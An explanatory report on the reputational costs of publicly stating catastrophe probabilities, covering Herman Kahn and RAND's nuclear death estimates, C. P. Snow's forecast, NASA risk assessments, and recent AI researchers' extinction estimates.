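# The reputational costs of publicly stating catastrophe probabilities

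## What counts as stating a catastrophe probability, and as paying for it?

Since the 1950s, military strategists, engineers, climate scientists, epidemiologists and AI researchers have publicly estimated the probability of disasters that could kill thousands of people, or everyone. Audiences have responded with praise, ridicule, lawsuits and indifference. A reputational cost is a speaker's loss of trust, standing, a position, funding or influence because of a public statement.

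Some public estimates of catastrophe concern how many people would die, and others concern how likely the catastrophe is. In 1960 Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with US Air Force funding, published *On Thermonuclear War*. It contained a table of possible postwar states in which the losses ran from two million people upward, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* (2005). Kahn was estimating the deaths a war would cause, so his table could be exactly right even if nuclear war were next to impossible. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

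### Death tolls, probabilities and tails

Kahn's kind of figure is a conditional death toll, which estimates how many people would die if an event happened but not how likely the event is. War planners counted such tolls in megadeaths, or millions of deaths. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, also made conditional estimates. Its report *The Effects of Nuclear War* gives best estimates of the impact on society if the weapons were used, and warns that the effects nobody can calculate in advance matter at least as much as those analysts try to quantify.

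Hubinger's figure is a catastrophe probability, a stated chance that a mass-casualty event will happen within a given period. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) proposed definitions of two such risks for climate research. Extinction risk is the probability of human extinction within a given timeframe. Global catastrophic risk is the probability of losing 25% of the world's population, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, within years or decades. They concede that the 25% threshold is partly arbitrary. A threshold is still useful because two people may give different percentages only because one defines a catastrophe as the loss of a tenth of humanity and the other as the loss of a quarter.

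Tail risk is the unlikely but very severe end of a range of possible outcomes. A standard example from climate science is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The best estimate is 3 °C, but Kemp and colleagues report an 18% probability that the true value is above 4.5 °C. A scientist who quotes that 18% is describing the tail of a temperature estimate and has not yet made a claim about deaths. A catastrophe probability also requires estimates of future emissions and of how well societies would cope.

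Probability and death toll combine by multiplication. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance over the next 20 years of a pandemic that would kill 100 million people:

0.02 × 100,000,000 = 2,000,000 expected deaths

"Expected" here means averaged over possible futures. In 98 out of 100 such futures the pandemic never comes, and in the other two it kills 100 million people. The average is two million deaths, although no single future has that toll. A speaker who gives only the probability or only the death toll leaves the number of expected deaths undetermined. "This would kill 100 million" is compatible with a probability of 0.001%, which makes 1,000 expected deaths, and with a probability of 50%, which makes 50 million.

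Even the product loses something. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as the same thing whenever the products match. They defined risk as a whole list of triplets, each one a scenario, its probability and its consequence. An invented list for the pandemic case might look like this, on the assumption that at most one of the outbreaks happens in the 20 years:

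| Scenario | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate outbreak | 10% | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Severe outbreak | 2% | 100 million | 2 million |
| Extreme outbreak | 0.1% | 3 billion | 3 million |

Adding the probabilities from the bottom row up gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve: a 0.1% chance of at least 3 billion deaths, 2.1% of at least 100 million, and 12.1% of at least a million. The one-in-a-thousand row accounts for over half of the 5.1 million expected deaths. A person who describes only the likeliest outbreak covers about 2% of those deaths, but describing only the extreme one will make them sound like a crank to anyone thinking about the likeliest. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, insists on including extremes in the calculation even when their probabilities look small, and notes that people who left out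 a rare scenario have defended themselves after the disaster by saying it was too unlikely to consider.

### What the percentage means when the event has never happened

The probability of a catastrophe is subjective because nobody can rerun the next decade many times and count the extinctions. It measures how strongly a person believes the event will happen, given what that person knows. Kaplan and Garrick give such numbers a fixed meaning using a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has, before a blind draw, that the coupon will be number 632 or lower. Someone who gives a horse a 0.632 chance of winning tomorrow is therefore stating an exact degree of confidence, even though the race happens only once.

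Some people object to putting any probability on AI doom. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments of optimists and pessimists about AI, records their argument that a valid probability needs prior occurrences and known mechanisms. That standard would also rule out much of ordinary safety engineering. The first nuclear power plants had no accident history of their own. According to Paté-Cornell, their analysts borrowed data from similar parts in naval submarine reactors, then multiplied through the chain of failures, using the probability of each failure given the ones before it. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, calculates the probability of an accident from the failure rates of a system's parts.

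A weaker version of the objection is more convincing. A reactor analyst can show the component estimates behind a probability and how they were combined. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has given such figures himself, calls them a "gut feeling" in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Both kinds of number are legitimate statements of belief, but they rest on very different amounts of evidence, and readers can't see that difference from a "10%" in a headline.

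Speakers can avoid percentages by using a verbal probability, such as "unlikely". Kahn thought this was a poor trade-off. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010) reprints a passage in which he wrote that only quantities communicate even intuitive notions with any accuracy, and that he had hedged his own quantities with words like "might" and "about". Some institutions compromise by giving the words fixed numerical meanings. The UN's climate panel, for example, uses "likely" for a chance of 66% or more.

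### Outcome, period, conditions

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an extinction probability such as "10%" is informative only if it comes with a clear endpoint, a time horizon and stated assumptions.

The endpoint matters because "doom" can refer to several outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose real influence over the future but may go on living, even comfortably. Multiplying a p(doom) that includes disempowerment by eight billion therefore doesn't give the expected number of deaths.

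The period matters just as much, because the same hazard would make very different headlines depending on the period used. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over a decade is about 1% a year and about 65% over a century.

Conditions are the easiest part of a forecast to lose or invent in retelling, and a speaker can end up answering for a forecast that nobody made. "A 10% chance if nothing is done" applies only if nobody acts. If there is an even chance that somebody acts, and acting removes the danger entirely, the overall probability is 5%. Hubinger's sentence changed in several ways when Maxwell (2026) reported it in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, an article on the San Francisco news site SFist. The headline changed "more than 10 percent" to 10%. The article's summary replaced the decade with "in the future" and added "without proper safeguards",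 a condition that is absent from the post as Fortune (2026) quotes it.

### What the costs look like

Reputational costs take several forms, and some are much easier to see than others.

- Attacks on character treat the estimate as a moral offence. One reviewer called Kahn's book "a moral tract on mass murder". The writer Cal Newport put into a title the charge that Anthropic had just threatened to kill billions of people, which turns a probability into a threat.
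- Attacks on motive or competence leave the speaker's morals alone, or nearly. Many people took Hubinger's post for either a communications gaffe or fear marketing, Axios reported, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public.
- A speaker can lose a job, a grant, or access to the officials who used to call for advice. Access is the hardest of these to document, since nobody announces an invitation that never went out.
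- An employer can disown the speaker. This differs from a speaker's own disclaimer, such as the one Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks gave when he wrote that he was posting in a personal capacity, as Fortune reported. Such disclaimers may not protect the employer: Newport's title names the company.
- Somebody can sue, over a false alarm, a false reassurance or a risk that an institution knew about and kept quiet.
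- Harassment, including threats, is aimed at the person and can continue long after everyone has forgotten the number.

An insult is only a sign of a reputational cost until somebody trusts, hires, funds or listens to the speaker less than before.

Ordinary scientific criticism, even when harsh, does not count as reputational harm here. Wohlstetter quotes a remark by the physicist Leo Szilard that Kahn liked: politicians ask "Why did he say it?" and scientists ask "Is it true?" Kaplan and Garrick describe an example of the scientific question. Critics of a well-known reactor study complained that any list of accident scenarios is incomplete, and that the scenarios nobody had thought of were the worrying ones. Kaplan and Garrick granted the point and proposed adding an "other" category with its own probability. A study's authors may dislike such criticism, but they lose nothing they were entitled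 to keep.

A practical test is whether the objection would still apply if someone else made the same claim. "You have left out scenarios" applies to anyone who publishes the same list, while "You are saying this to sell shares" depends on who published it. Szilard's distinction is less clear for subjective probabilities. A reader can rework a reactor calculation and ignore who did it, but a gut feeling comes with no working to check, so the reader has to judge it largely by the person. Paté-Cornell warns that experts may shade their judgments to fit their own preferences. Asking about motive is then a reasonable part of weighing the evidence, as long as the answer is used to lower confidence in the number and not as a reason to think it false.

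Speakers can also gain fame and influence, so a tally that records only the attacks on them will be wrong. Kahn's book sold 30,000 copies, and The New York Review of Books credited it with bringing him international fame while making him "the monster of our nuclear nightmares". A speaker can become famous with one audience and distrusted by another at the same time. Kemp and colleagues cite the 1983 idea of "nuclear winter", which stirred public concern and efforts at disarmament.

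### Why famous cases mislead

Studying well-known people who stated a catastrophe probability can exaggerate how often speakers suffer for it, because people are more likely to remember the cases that ended badly. Suppose 100 experts privately hold the same alarming estimate and 40 of them state it publicly. Four of the 40 lose their jobs, and the other 36 are met with indifference. Journalists remember the four who lost their jobs and one of the others. A historian working from those five cases would conclude that four in five speakers lost their jobs, when the true rate was one in ten.

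The error can also run the other way. If the silent 60 kept quiet because they had the least tolerant employers, then one in ten understates how many of them would have been punished for speaking. Such people are hard to count because they make no public statement and so aren't punished for one, but there are signs that they exist. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation post Hubinger was endorsing, wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing in the press but voice fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), though this is one person's report about unnamed colleagues. Kemp and colleagues describe a culture in climate science of erring on the side of "least drama" to avoid seeming alarmist, which other writers call scientific reticence.

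It is also hard to tell what the audience was reacting to. According to the Washington Examiner, Kahn's ideas were mainstream at RAND, but his style set him apart, as he joked about nuclear war and argued for a huge civil defence programme. His critics may have hated the death tolls, the jokes, the policy or all three. Hubinger gave his percentage in a post supporting a colleague who had just quit, and in the same post he admitted that Anthropic had no plan for solving alignment in superintelligent systems. Marks, another colleague, wrote that week that AI could cause human extinction and gave no percentage in the sentences that the press quoted, but he is a poor control because he and Hubinger hold different jobs and chose different words.

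To isolate the effect of the number, a researcher has to change only the number. The cleanest design shows randomly chosen readers the same statement by the same speaker, with "a 10% chance within a decade" in some copies and "a real possibility within a decade" in others. Varying the figure between 1% and 10% would separate the reputational harm of giving any number from the harm of giving an alarming one. Replacing the probability with a conditional death toll would compare Kahn's kind of statement with Hubinger's. Researchers can also keep the number fixed and vary the tone, the policy demand or the speaker's financial interest.

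Experiments like these measure what strangers think a few minutes after reading, so they cannot detect a grant denied five years later. To detect that, researchers would need to choose whom to study before knowing how their careers turned out, for instance by including everyone who answered a confidential survey about a risk. They could then compare the careers of those who published a figure with those of colleagues who held similar views at the same rank and did not. Measuring the effect of being wrong requires a separate comparison, between speakers whose forecasts turned out well and those whose forecasts turned out badly. A single event is weak evidence for sorting speakers this way, because if the catastrophe does not happen, a person who said 0% had given that outcome a probability of 1, and a person who said 10% had given it 0.9.

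## How were Herman Kahn and RAND treated after their nuclear death estimates?

RAND started in the late 1940s, when the US Air Force began paying civilians to think about future wars. Its physicists, economists and mathematicians developed systems analysis, which applies quantitative methods from economics to military choices, and they rehearsed crises in role-playing games. No country had fought a nuclear war against an opponent that could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the staff had to calculate the effects of such a war. Kahn arrived as a physicist to help with work on the hydrogen bomb. According to the Washington Examiner, he moved to strategy after realising that he was not nearly as good as the physicists he was assisting.

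In 1958, two years before Kahn's book, a study by one of his colleagues first got RAND into public trouble for this kind of research.

### The surrender study that the Senate banned

On August 8, 1958, Thomas Phillips, a retired general who wrote on military affairs for the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, reported that three nonprofit agencies were doing studies for the Defense Department on whether the United States could survive an all-out nuclear attack and keep fighting. He wrote that one of them was studying when surrender would be better than continuing a lost war. People in Washington connected the article with *Strategic Surrender*, a new book by Paul Kecskemeti of RAND, largely because of its title.

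Kecskemeti's book was mostly a history of four surrenders in the Second World War. In *Strategic Surrender*, a review in Air Force magazine, Amrine (1958) counted 184 of the book's 258 pages on that history and only thirteen on possible future surrender policies. In those pages, Kecskemeti considered whether a country that could destroy another's forces in a first strike might obtain a surrender without fighting, but he named neither the United States nor the Soviet Union. RAND stated publicly that the book nowhere dealt with "any hypothetical US surrender".

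The statement didn't help. American Diplomacy's *The Better Dead Than Red Amendment* (2004) describes how Senator Richard Russell of Georgia attached an amendment to a spending bill. The amendment barred federal money for any study of when or how the country should surrender, and cut off the pay of any official who proposed or commissioned one. Styles Bridges of New Hampshire wanted any government employee who had taken part in such a study "promptly discharged", and called their work a Communist technique for softening up the public. Richard Neuberger of Oregon asked whether the Senate would also legislate against painting the White House green if a newspaper reported that the president planned to.

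By then several senators disliked the amendment but voted for it anyway. Two of them explained that voting against it would look like a willingness to surrender, even though voting for it would suggest that somebody really had been planning a surrender. The amendment, which dealt with what Time called "the year's silliest issue", passed by 88 to 2.

The Senate threatened both research money and salaries, but this institutional punishment was mostly symbolic. American Diplomacy describes the resulting law as having no consequences, and the White House had already said that it would never spend money on such a study. Party politics was also a major cause. Stuart Symington, the senator who first raised Phillips's article, had presidential ambitions and wanted to show that Eisenhower had neglected defence.

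The Senate's amendment outlawed studies of surrender but not estimates of the dead, although Congress had heard some terrible ones. In *More About Strategic Surrender*, a letter to Air Force magazine that November, Phillips explained which studies he had meant. One, from the Operations Research Office that Johns Hopkins University ran for the Army, estimated 15 million to 90 million American dead, depending on the attack and the defences. The office's director had based testimony to a House subcommittee on it. Phillips thought that nobody could reach such figures without also asking whether the country should stop fighting while it still had something to bargain with.

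The Senate was also willing to consider surviving a nuclear war. In January 1960, seventeen months after the vote, it printed a RAND study by Kahn as an official document. *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (Kahn, 1960) discussed the genetic damage, medical problems and long recovery that leaders would have to weigh in deciding whether to go to war.

### What Kahn calculated

*On Thermonuclear War* grew out of Kahn's disagreement with massive retaliation, Eisenhower's threat to answer a major Soviet attack with an all-out nuclear strike. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons. If keeping the promise meant the death of nearly every American, no president would keep it, and Soviet leaders could work that out. Kahn concluded that the promise would deter them only if Americans could expect to survive a war as a nation, which would depend on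 how many Americans died. In an extract that Air Force magazine printed in 1960, he warned that the country was otherwise drifting into a nonaggression treaty guaranteed by "almost 200,000,000 American hostages."

Kahn's table of "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States" had seven rows. The percentages below are this report's own, calculated by dividing his death tolls by a population of 179 million, the figure in an official study of the period.

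| Americans dead | Share of the population | Time to economic recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1% | 1 year |
| 5 million | 3% | 2 years |
| 10 million | 6% | 5 years |
| 20 million | 11% | 10 years |
| 40 million | 22% | 20 years |
| 80 million | 45% | 50 years |
| 160 million | 89% | 100 years |

The recovery times work out at about one year for every two million dead, and slightly longer in the last two rows. Numbers this round look like a scale for comparing wars and probably didn't come from a model of a particular attack. Kahn cared most about the comparison. According to Wohlstetter's compendium of his writings, he thought the public in the early 1950s had found it hard to tell a war with 2 million dead from one with 100 million. A Hoover Institution summary gives the book's message as "disasters come in very different sizes."

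To support the figures in the recovery column, Kahn divided the United States into an "A country" of the fifty to a hundred largest cities and a "B country" of everything else. He argued that B could survive the loss of A and rebuild it. His precedent was the Soviet Union, which had lost a third of its wealth in the Second World War and, by his account, rebuilt in six years.

Civil defence determined which row the country would end up in. With shelters, evacuation and stockpiles, the same attack would kill far fewer people and leave survivors the means to start again. Kahn planned this in great detail. Christianity Today's *How to Think the Unthinkable* (2005) describes his proposal for inspectors to grade irradiated food from A to E. Grade A, with the least radioactive strontium, would go to children and pregnant women. People over forty could eat grade D, since cancers from strontium take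 decades to develop, and animals would get E. He also proposed encouraging mining under cities so the mines could serve as shelters. The American Conservative's *Clown Prince of Nuclear War* quotes his price list, from a "Cheap Starter Set" at $200 million to a "Luxurious" programme at $20 billion.

Kahn held that if the country prepared well enough, most survivors of a nuclear war could still have "normal and happy lives". This is the weakest part of his book. Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi, whose *The Worlds of Herman Kahn* (2005) is the main scholarly history of the episode, thought his plans far-fetched and called it folly to play down the scientific uncertainty about survival after a war. A reviewer of her book in the Washington Examiner found this unfair, because Kahn kept admitting to "chilling uncertainties" and said that no policymaker could comfortably go to war on the strength of his speculations.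 Both can be right, because Kahn hedged constantly in the text, but those hedges do little to convey the uncertainty to a reader looking at a figure of "20 years" in a table. Researchers also later proposed effects that he had not included, such as nuclear winter in the 1980s.

The table has no column for how likely any of these wars was. Kahn became notorious for putting numbers on nuclear war, but he was much vaguer about its likelihood and never gave a proper probability. Wohlstetter reports that Kahn feared a "cataclysm" by 2000 and perhaps as early as 1965. In 1962 Kahn gave the existing balance between the powers "a small number of decades", and labelled this his own undocumented estimate. Three years later he wrote that nobody really knew the probability of things going wrong.

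### The reviews and the film

James Newman, a mathematician and an editor of Scientific American, reviewed the book in the magazine in March 1961. He asked whether Herman Kahn really existed, since "No one could write like this. No one could think like this." The review called the book a tract on mass murder and accused Kahn of explaining how to get away with the crime. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* (1963) quotes another of Newman's phrases, "bloodthirsty irrationality". None of these criticisms addresses whether recovery from 20 million deaths would take ten years or fifty.

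Kahn offered the magazine an article in reply. Its editor, Dennis Flanagan, turned him down and said that he would rather think about how to prevent nuclear war. The refusal was a modest but real penalty for a researcher whom a leading science magazine had just called a planner of murder. Kahn, who already weighed about 300 pounds, responded publicly that he had gained another ten to settle the doubts about his existence.

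Dissent, a left-wing quarterly, responded to Kahn's book with a comic story that gave him no argument to rebut. Under the book's title and publication details, it ran *And Where Will I Get A Malted?*, about a man who falls asleep at mass meetings, in the synagogue and during seven big fires. Dissent credited the story to Moishe Nadir, a Yiddish humorist who had died in 1943.

Other critics on the left did engage with the work. *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, also in Dissent, objected that Kahn and his fellow strategists made "oracular statements" that drew their authority from a supposed connection to the findings of an academic discipline, which made anyone who disagreed look biased or ignorant. New Left Review said that civil defence could of course reduce casualties, and that if everyone moved to the moon, a nuclear war on earth would kill very few people. It then examined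 Kahn's use of simplified models borrowed from physics and judged that he had substantiated few of his conclusions. Some of this criticism was rude, but it was aimed at Kahn's method, and another author who used that method would have met the same objections.

In November 1963 Marcus Raskin, who had worked on disarmament for the National Security Council, turned the criticism to the war planners' motives in an essay for The New York Review of Books. Its title, "The Megadeath Intellectuals", named the planners after their unit for a million deaths. In a furious letter to the Review, the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter (not the John Wohlstetter who compiled Kahn's writings) said Raskin held that a desire for "rewards in money and power and prestige" drove most of the arms debate.

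Albert Wohlstetter answered that "Even a devil might state a truth." He also pointed out that scientists whom Raskin admired had taken defence money. Herbert York had run the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Jerome Wiesner headed a laboratory at MIT that worked under defence contracts. Raskin's charge fits Kahn particularly badly, because Kahn was campaigning for civil defence, which competed for money with the Air Force, RAND's main client. Louis Menand wrote in a New Yorker essay, which Daily Kos quotes, that RAND was wary of civil defence because money for fallout shelters would not go to the Air Force.

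Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* followed in January 1964. Its plot centers on a doomsday machine that automatically destroys life on earth in response to an attack, an idea Kubrick took from Kahn's book. General Turgidson echoes Kahn's table when he urges the president to choose between "two admittedly regrettable, but nevertheless distinguishable, postwar environments", one with 20 million dead and the other with 150 million. He has a binder marked "World Targets in Megadeaths".

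Kahn invented the doomsday machine to ridicule massive retaliation. He reasoned that if threatening to kill everyone was such a good deterrent, the ideal deterrent would be a device that carried out the threat without fail, yet hardly anybody would want one. Commentary's *Know-It-All* complains that Kubrick chose not to read Kahn properly. According to the Washington Examiner, Kahn met Kubrick, liked *Dr. Strangelove*, and asked for a royalty because the film used his lines. However, Times Higher Education's *Prophet of doom who saw hell on earth* (2005) says that the nickname Dr. Strangelove annoyed him greatly.

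### Kahn's answer

Kahn replied at length in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962). Its opening chapter, "In Defense of Thinking," begins with forced prostitution in Victorian England, where brothels held thousands of girls against their will. The trade continued there for years after most of the Continent had stamped it out, and Kahn blamed this partly on a moral code that made it indecent to discuss. He thought the refusal to talk about nuclear war was also protecting something that people hated.

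The analogy is imperfect because talking about forced prostitution does not make it more attractive, whereas Kahn's critics feared that talk of surviving a nuclear war would make leaders more willing to start one. Kahn answered that thermonuclear war might seem immoral, insane or highly unlikely, "but it is not impossible", so ignorance of it was dangerous too.

Kahn answered the charge of coldness by arguing that an analyst cannot think creatively about these problems while being conscious of the human tragedy at every moment. He recommended "disciplined empathy". He said he was tempted to ask critics of RAND's icy rationality whether they would prefer a warm, human error. He defended his jokes on practical grounds. "People in a state of horror are not good analysts", he said, and humour kept audiences awake and broke up their assumptions during briefings that could last three days.

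### What happened to his career

Some of the people who praised Kahn wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. According to The American Conservative, Senator Hubert Humphrey put an abridged version of *On Thermonuclear War* into the Congressional Record and called it an honour. Norman Thomas, the veteran socialist, thought Kahn deserved the attention of those who believed in universal disarmament. Christianity Today reports that Kahn earned the respect of Bertrand Russell, the philosopher who campaigned against the bomb. The physicist Ralph Lapp classed Kahn among the disarmers.

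The writer Norman Podhoretz said he would sooner send a sceptic to Kahn's works than to the pacifists' to convince him that the balance of terror offered no security (quoted in Reason's *On Herman Kahn*, 2005). Kahn's death estimates were useful to anyone who wanted to show how badly deterrence could fail, whatever Kahn himself meant to do about it.

Kahn left RAND and in 1961 founded the Hudson Institute, his own research organisation near New York. The move does not seem to have hurt his career. The Pentagon paid Hudson for research, and Commentary reports that in the late 1960s Kahn was deeply involved in its plans for handing the Vietnam War over to South Vietnamese forces. He also built a second career in long-range forecasting. The American Conservative records one official sanction, the loss of his security clearance in 1953, but that was seven years before the book and was over his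 and his wife's family's left-wing associations.

Kahn's influence is disputed. Commentary says that his briefings and studies undoubtedly had a major effect on Pentagon thinking in the 1950s and 1960s. The American Conservative says that he "never came close to the real levers of power". New Left Review is probably the most useful source, because it was hostile to him. Its review of his second book conceded that his thesis about controlled nuclear wars had become orthodoxy among western strategists, then complained that his reputation was undeserved. Kahn largely failed on civil defence, the part of his programme that mattered most to him. Menand writes that Eisenhower had opposed it partly because he didn't believe that anyone could survive a nuclear war and partly because of the expense.

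So Kahn lost the respect of much of the educated public but kept that of most of the people who commissioned his work. By 2005 some of the disapproval had faded. Jack Harris, vice-chairman of British Pugwash, the national branch of a scientists' movement against nuclear weapons, ended his review in Times Higher Education by suggesting "Perhaps we need another Herman Kahn" to shake people out of their complacency.

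### C. P. Snow's certainty

In December 1960, the year Kahn's book appeared, the British novelist and former physicist C. P. Snow made a much bolder claim to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. He said that if the nuclear arms race continued and spread to other countries, some of the bombs would go off within ten years, through accident, folly or madness. He called this a certainty. Limiting nuclear arms was also risky, he said, but "Between a risk and a certainty, a sane man does not hesitate."

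Snow had supplied an outcome, a period and a condition, which makes his claim a conditional catastrophe probability of 100%. His reasoning was statistical: if enough countries make enough weapons, some will eventually explode. That holds over a long enough time for any yearly risk that stays above some fixed level, but it doesn't produce a deadline of ten years. Even a 37% chance of an explosion every single year, which is enormously high, adds up to only 99% over a decade:

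1 − (1 − 0.37)¹⁰ ≈ 0.99

The decade passed without a nuclear explosion in war or by accident. Snow's defenders could say that the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests had changed the conditions, though the arsenals kept growing and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

The forecast seems to have done Snow very little harm. The journal Science printed the speech the following month, and in 1964 he became a peer and a junior minister. The most savage attack on him in those years came from the literary critic F. R. Leavis, over Snow's views on science and literature. Kahn, however, objected to the reasoning. In a 1962 passage that Wohlstetter reprints, he criticised people who wanted the choice to be one "between a risk and the certainty of disaster", and wrote that an intelligent and responsible person could not pose the problem so simply. The wording is close enough to Snow's that Kahn probably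 had him in mind.

Snow kept his standing after giving an alarming and plainly overconfident probability, while Kahn came to be seen as a monster after giving conditional death tolls that he had hedged. The comparison is imperfect because Snow was already famous and Kahn was not.

### The numbers, the jokes or the shelters

Large death tolls alone probably don't explain the damage to Kahn's reputation, since others at RAND published them too. *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (Wohlstetter and Rowen, 1959) described "only small damage" to Soviet cities as "say, 10 million Russian dead", which is as cold as anything in Kahn. RAND went on publishing estimates after the scandal. *The Postattack Population of the United States* (Lowry, 1966) simulated five attacks under varying assumptions and found that between 2% and 62% of the population would die. A secret government study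 of a possible war in 1961, since published by the National Security Archive, projected about 50 million American dead, well within the range of Kahn's table.

None of these authors became a household name, but hardly anyone outside the profession read them, whereas Kahn's book reached tens of thousands of people. The comparison therefore can't completely rule out the numbers as a cause of the public reaction to Kahn. Harris thought the nonchalant mention of tens of millions of casualties was exactly what upset the American public, an explanation that concerns tone as much as numbers.

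By 1965, when he published *On Escalation*, Kahn had dropped most of the jokes, but he was still writing about limited nuclear wars and how to survive them. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books wrote that the first book's loose vocabulary had made Kahn seem callous "when he was probably only trying to be unemotional". The reviewer found the new book cautious, even benign, and said parts of it were "not the counsel of a monster". Five years had passed and the later book said more about arms control, so the milder style can't fully explain the milder review.

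Commentary describes military audiences as delighted by Kahn's jokes in briefings, but the same material appalled people who read it in print. An officer who had spent two days with Kahn knew that the line about parents learning to love two-headed children twice as much came from a man trying to prevent a war, but magazine readers saw the line without that context.

Kahn's jokes often doubled as policy advice. He wanted survivors to carry radiation meters because "if one man vomits, everybody vomits", and people with no radiation sickness would believe that they had it. This was a sensible observation about panic, but in the book he illustrated it with a survivor ordering a vomiting companion to pull himself together and get back to work because he had received only a ten-roentgen dose. The 1965 reviewer remembered this as sick humour, but a reader could hate it just as much for suggesting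 that people would go back to work.

Kahn's policy of making war survivable explains the most about the hostility toward him. Newman complained about getting away with mass murder, which is a different charge from counting the victims. The New York Review of Books described the fear behind such reactions: for most people, the "unthinkability" of nuclear war "is the only guarantee of its improbability". On that view, every shelter Kahn proposed made war a little more likely, and a solemn version of his book would have been just as dangerous. The policy explanation also fits the cases of Snow, who accompanied his certainty with a plea to limit the weapons, and of Russell and Thomas, who could accept Kahn's death tolls without accepting his shelters.

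The Senate's behaviour fits too. The surrender study contained no jokes and didn't discuss an American surrender. Yet 88 senators voted against what they thought it recommended, though they had raised no similar objection to an estimate of 90 million dead.

The numbers could still have offended readers. To argue for shelters, Kahn had to ask people to prefer 20 million dead to 40 million, and then to say what the difference was worth in dollars. Psychologists have since tested how people react to such taboo trade-offs between lives and money. If Kahn had recommended shelters without a table, he would have spared his readers that comparison, but he would have had trouble explaining why the $20 billion programme was better than the $200 million one.

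## What have institutions done with their own accident probabilities?

Kahn published death tolls without probabilities. Engineers who build rockets and reactors have had to estimate the probabilities too, and their employers wanted to keep the machines running. A high accident probability could end the programme that had paid for the estimate.

### A small fault tree

Analysts often build a probabilistic risk assessment from fault trees. They write the accident at the top and work downward through everything that could cause it, until they reach parts with known failure rates. Boeing and Bell Labs developed fault trees around 1960 to evaluate launch systems for nuclear weapons, according to Boyer (2018), a risk analyst at NASA.

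Take a reactor whose emergency cooling has two pumps and one power supply. Either pump can do the job alone, but neither works without power. With invented chances of failure each time the system has to start, the tree looks like this:

- Cooling fails if the power fails OR both pumps fail
  - Power fails: 0.001
  - Both pumps fail if pump A fails AND pump B fails
    - Pump A fails: 0.01
    - Pump B fails: 0.01

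Analysts multiply the probabilities under an AND. Under an OR they can simply add them, which is nearly exact when the numbers are small:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 (both pumps fail)

0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011 (cooling fails)

If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, the yearly chance of a break with no emergency cooling is 0.001 × 0.0011, or about one in 900,000. The tree also shows that the power supply accounts for ten of every eleven cooling failures, so adding a second one would help a lot, whereas a third pump would be nearly useless.

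Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 assumes that the pumps fail independently. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* gives the example of two valves with a similar design and the same workload and environment, which are more likely to fail together than their separate failure rates imply. If one pump failure in ten has a cause that also stops the other pump, the chance of losing both rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011, and the chance of losing cooling roughly doubles.

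Small errors in the failure rates also add up. The Los Angeles Times' *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice* mentions a report that the space shuttle Discovery had 1,232 parts that could each cause mission failure. If each part has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1.22%. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, it is about 12%. Few engineers could test a part often enough to tell those two rates apart.

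### The Apollo number

The best-known story of an institution suppressing its own risk estimate comes from *The Space Shuttle* (Bell and Esch, 1989), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. According to the article, a risk assessment early in the Apollo programme put the chance of landing men on the moon and returning them safely at under 5%. NASA's administrator felt that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" if the public saw them, and he ended the work. The article drew on interviews and had no references.

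People at NASA have retold the story with varying confidence. *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (Jones, 2019) treats the administrator's decision as fact. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for NASA Managers and Practitioners* (Stamatelatos, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2002) begins the story with "Legend has it" and gives no figure. Jones also quotes a calculation by the design team under Joseph Shea, the Apollo programme manager, that 30 astronauts would die before three came home. With crews of three, that means ten lost crews for each success, or a success rate of about 9%.

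NASA's internal *Apollo Reliability and Quality Assurance Program Quarterly Status Report* (1965) gives much better odds. The programme's goals were 0.90 for mission success and 0.999 for crew safety. When the reliability office combined the contract values for the rocket stages, the command module and the lunar lander, it got only 0.73 and 0.96. These values were targets that managers had apportioned to each part, not forecasts, and they left out ground equipment. Still, it would be odd for engineers who believed in a 5% chance of success to be arguing over the gap between 73% and 90%.

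The flight record is also evidence against the 5% figure. Apollo attempted seven moon landings and completed six. If each attempt had had a 5% chance of success, the probability of at least six successes would have been about one in ten million. With a 73% chance, it would have been about 40%. Somebody may well have calculated 5% for an early design that engineers then improved, but the figure was badly wrong for the spacecraft that flew.

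NASA didn't stop calculating, either. The 1965 report said the next quarter's issue would include the first real predictions for the landing mission, and *Reliability Prediction Activities in the Apollo Program* (White and Hock, 1967) described prediction work that was still going on and had helped designers. NASA most likely gave up on estimating an overall probability of disaster but kept doing the calculations for components.

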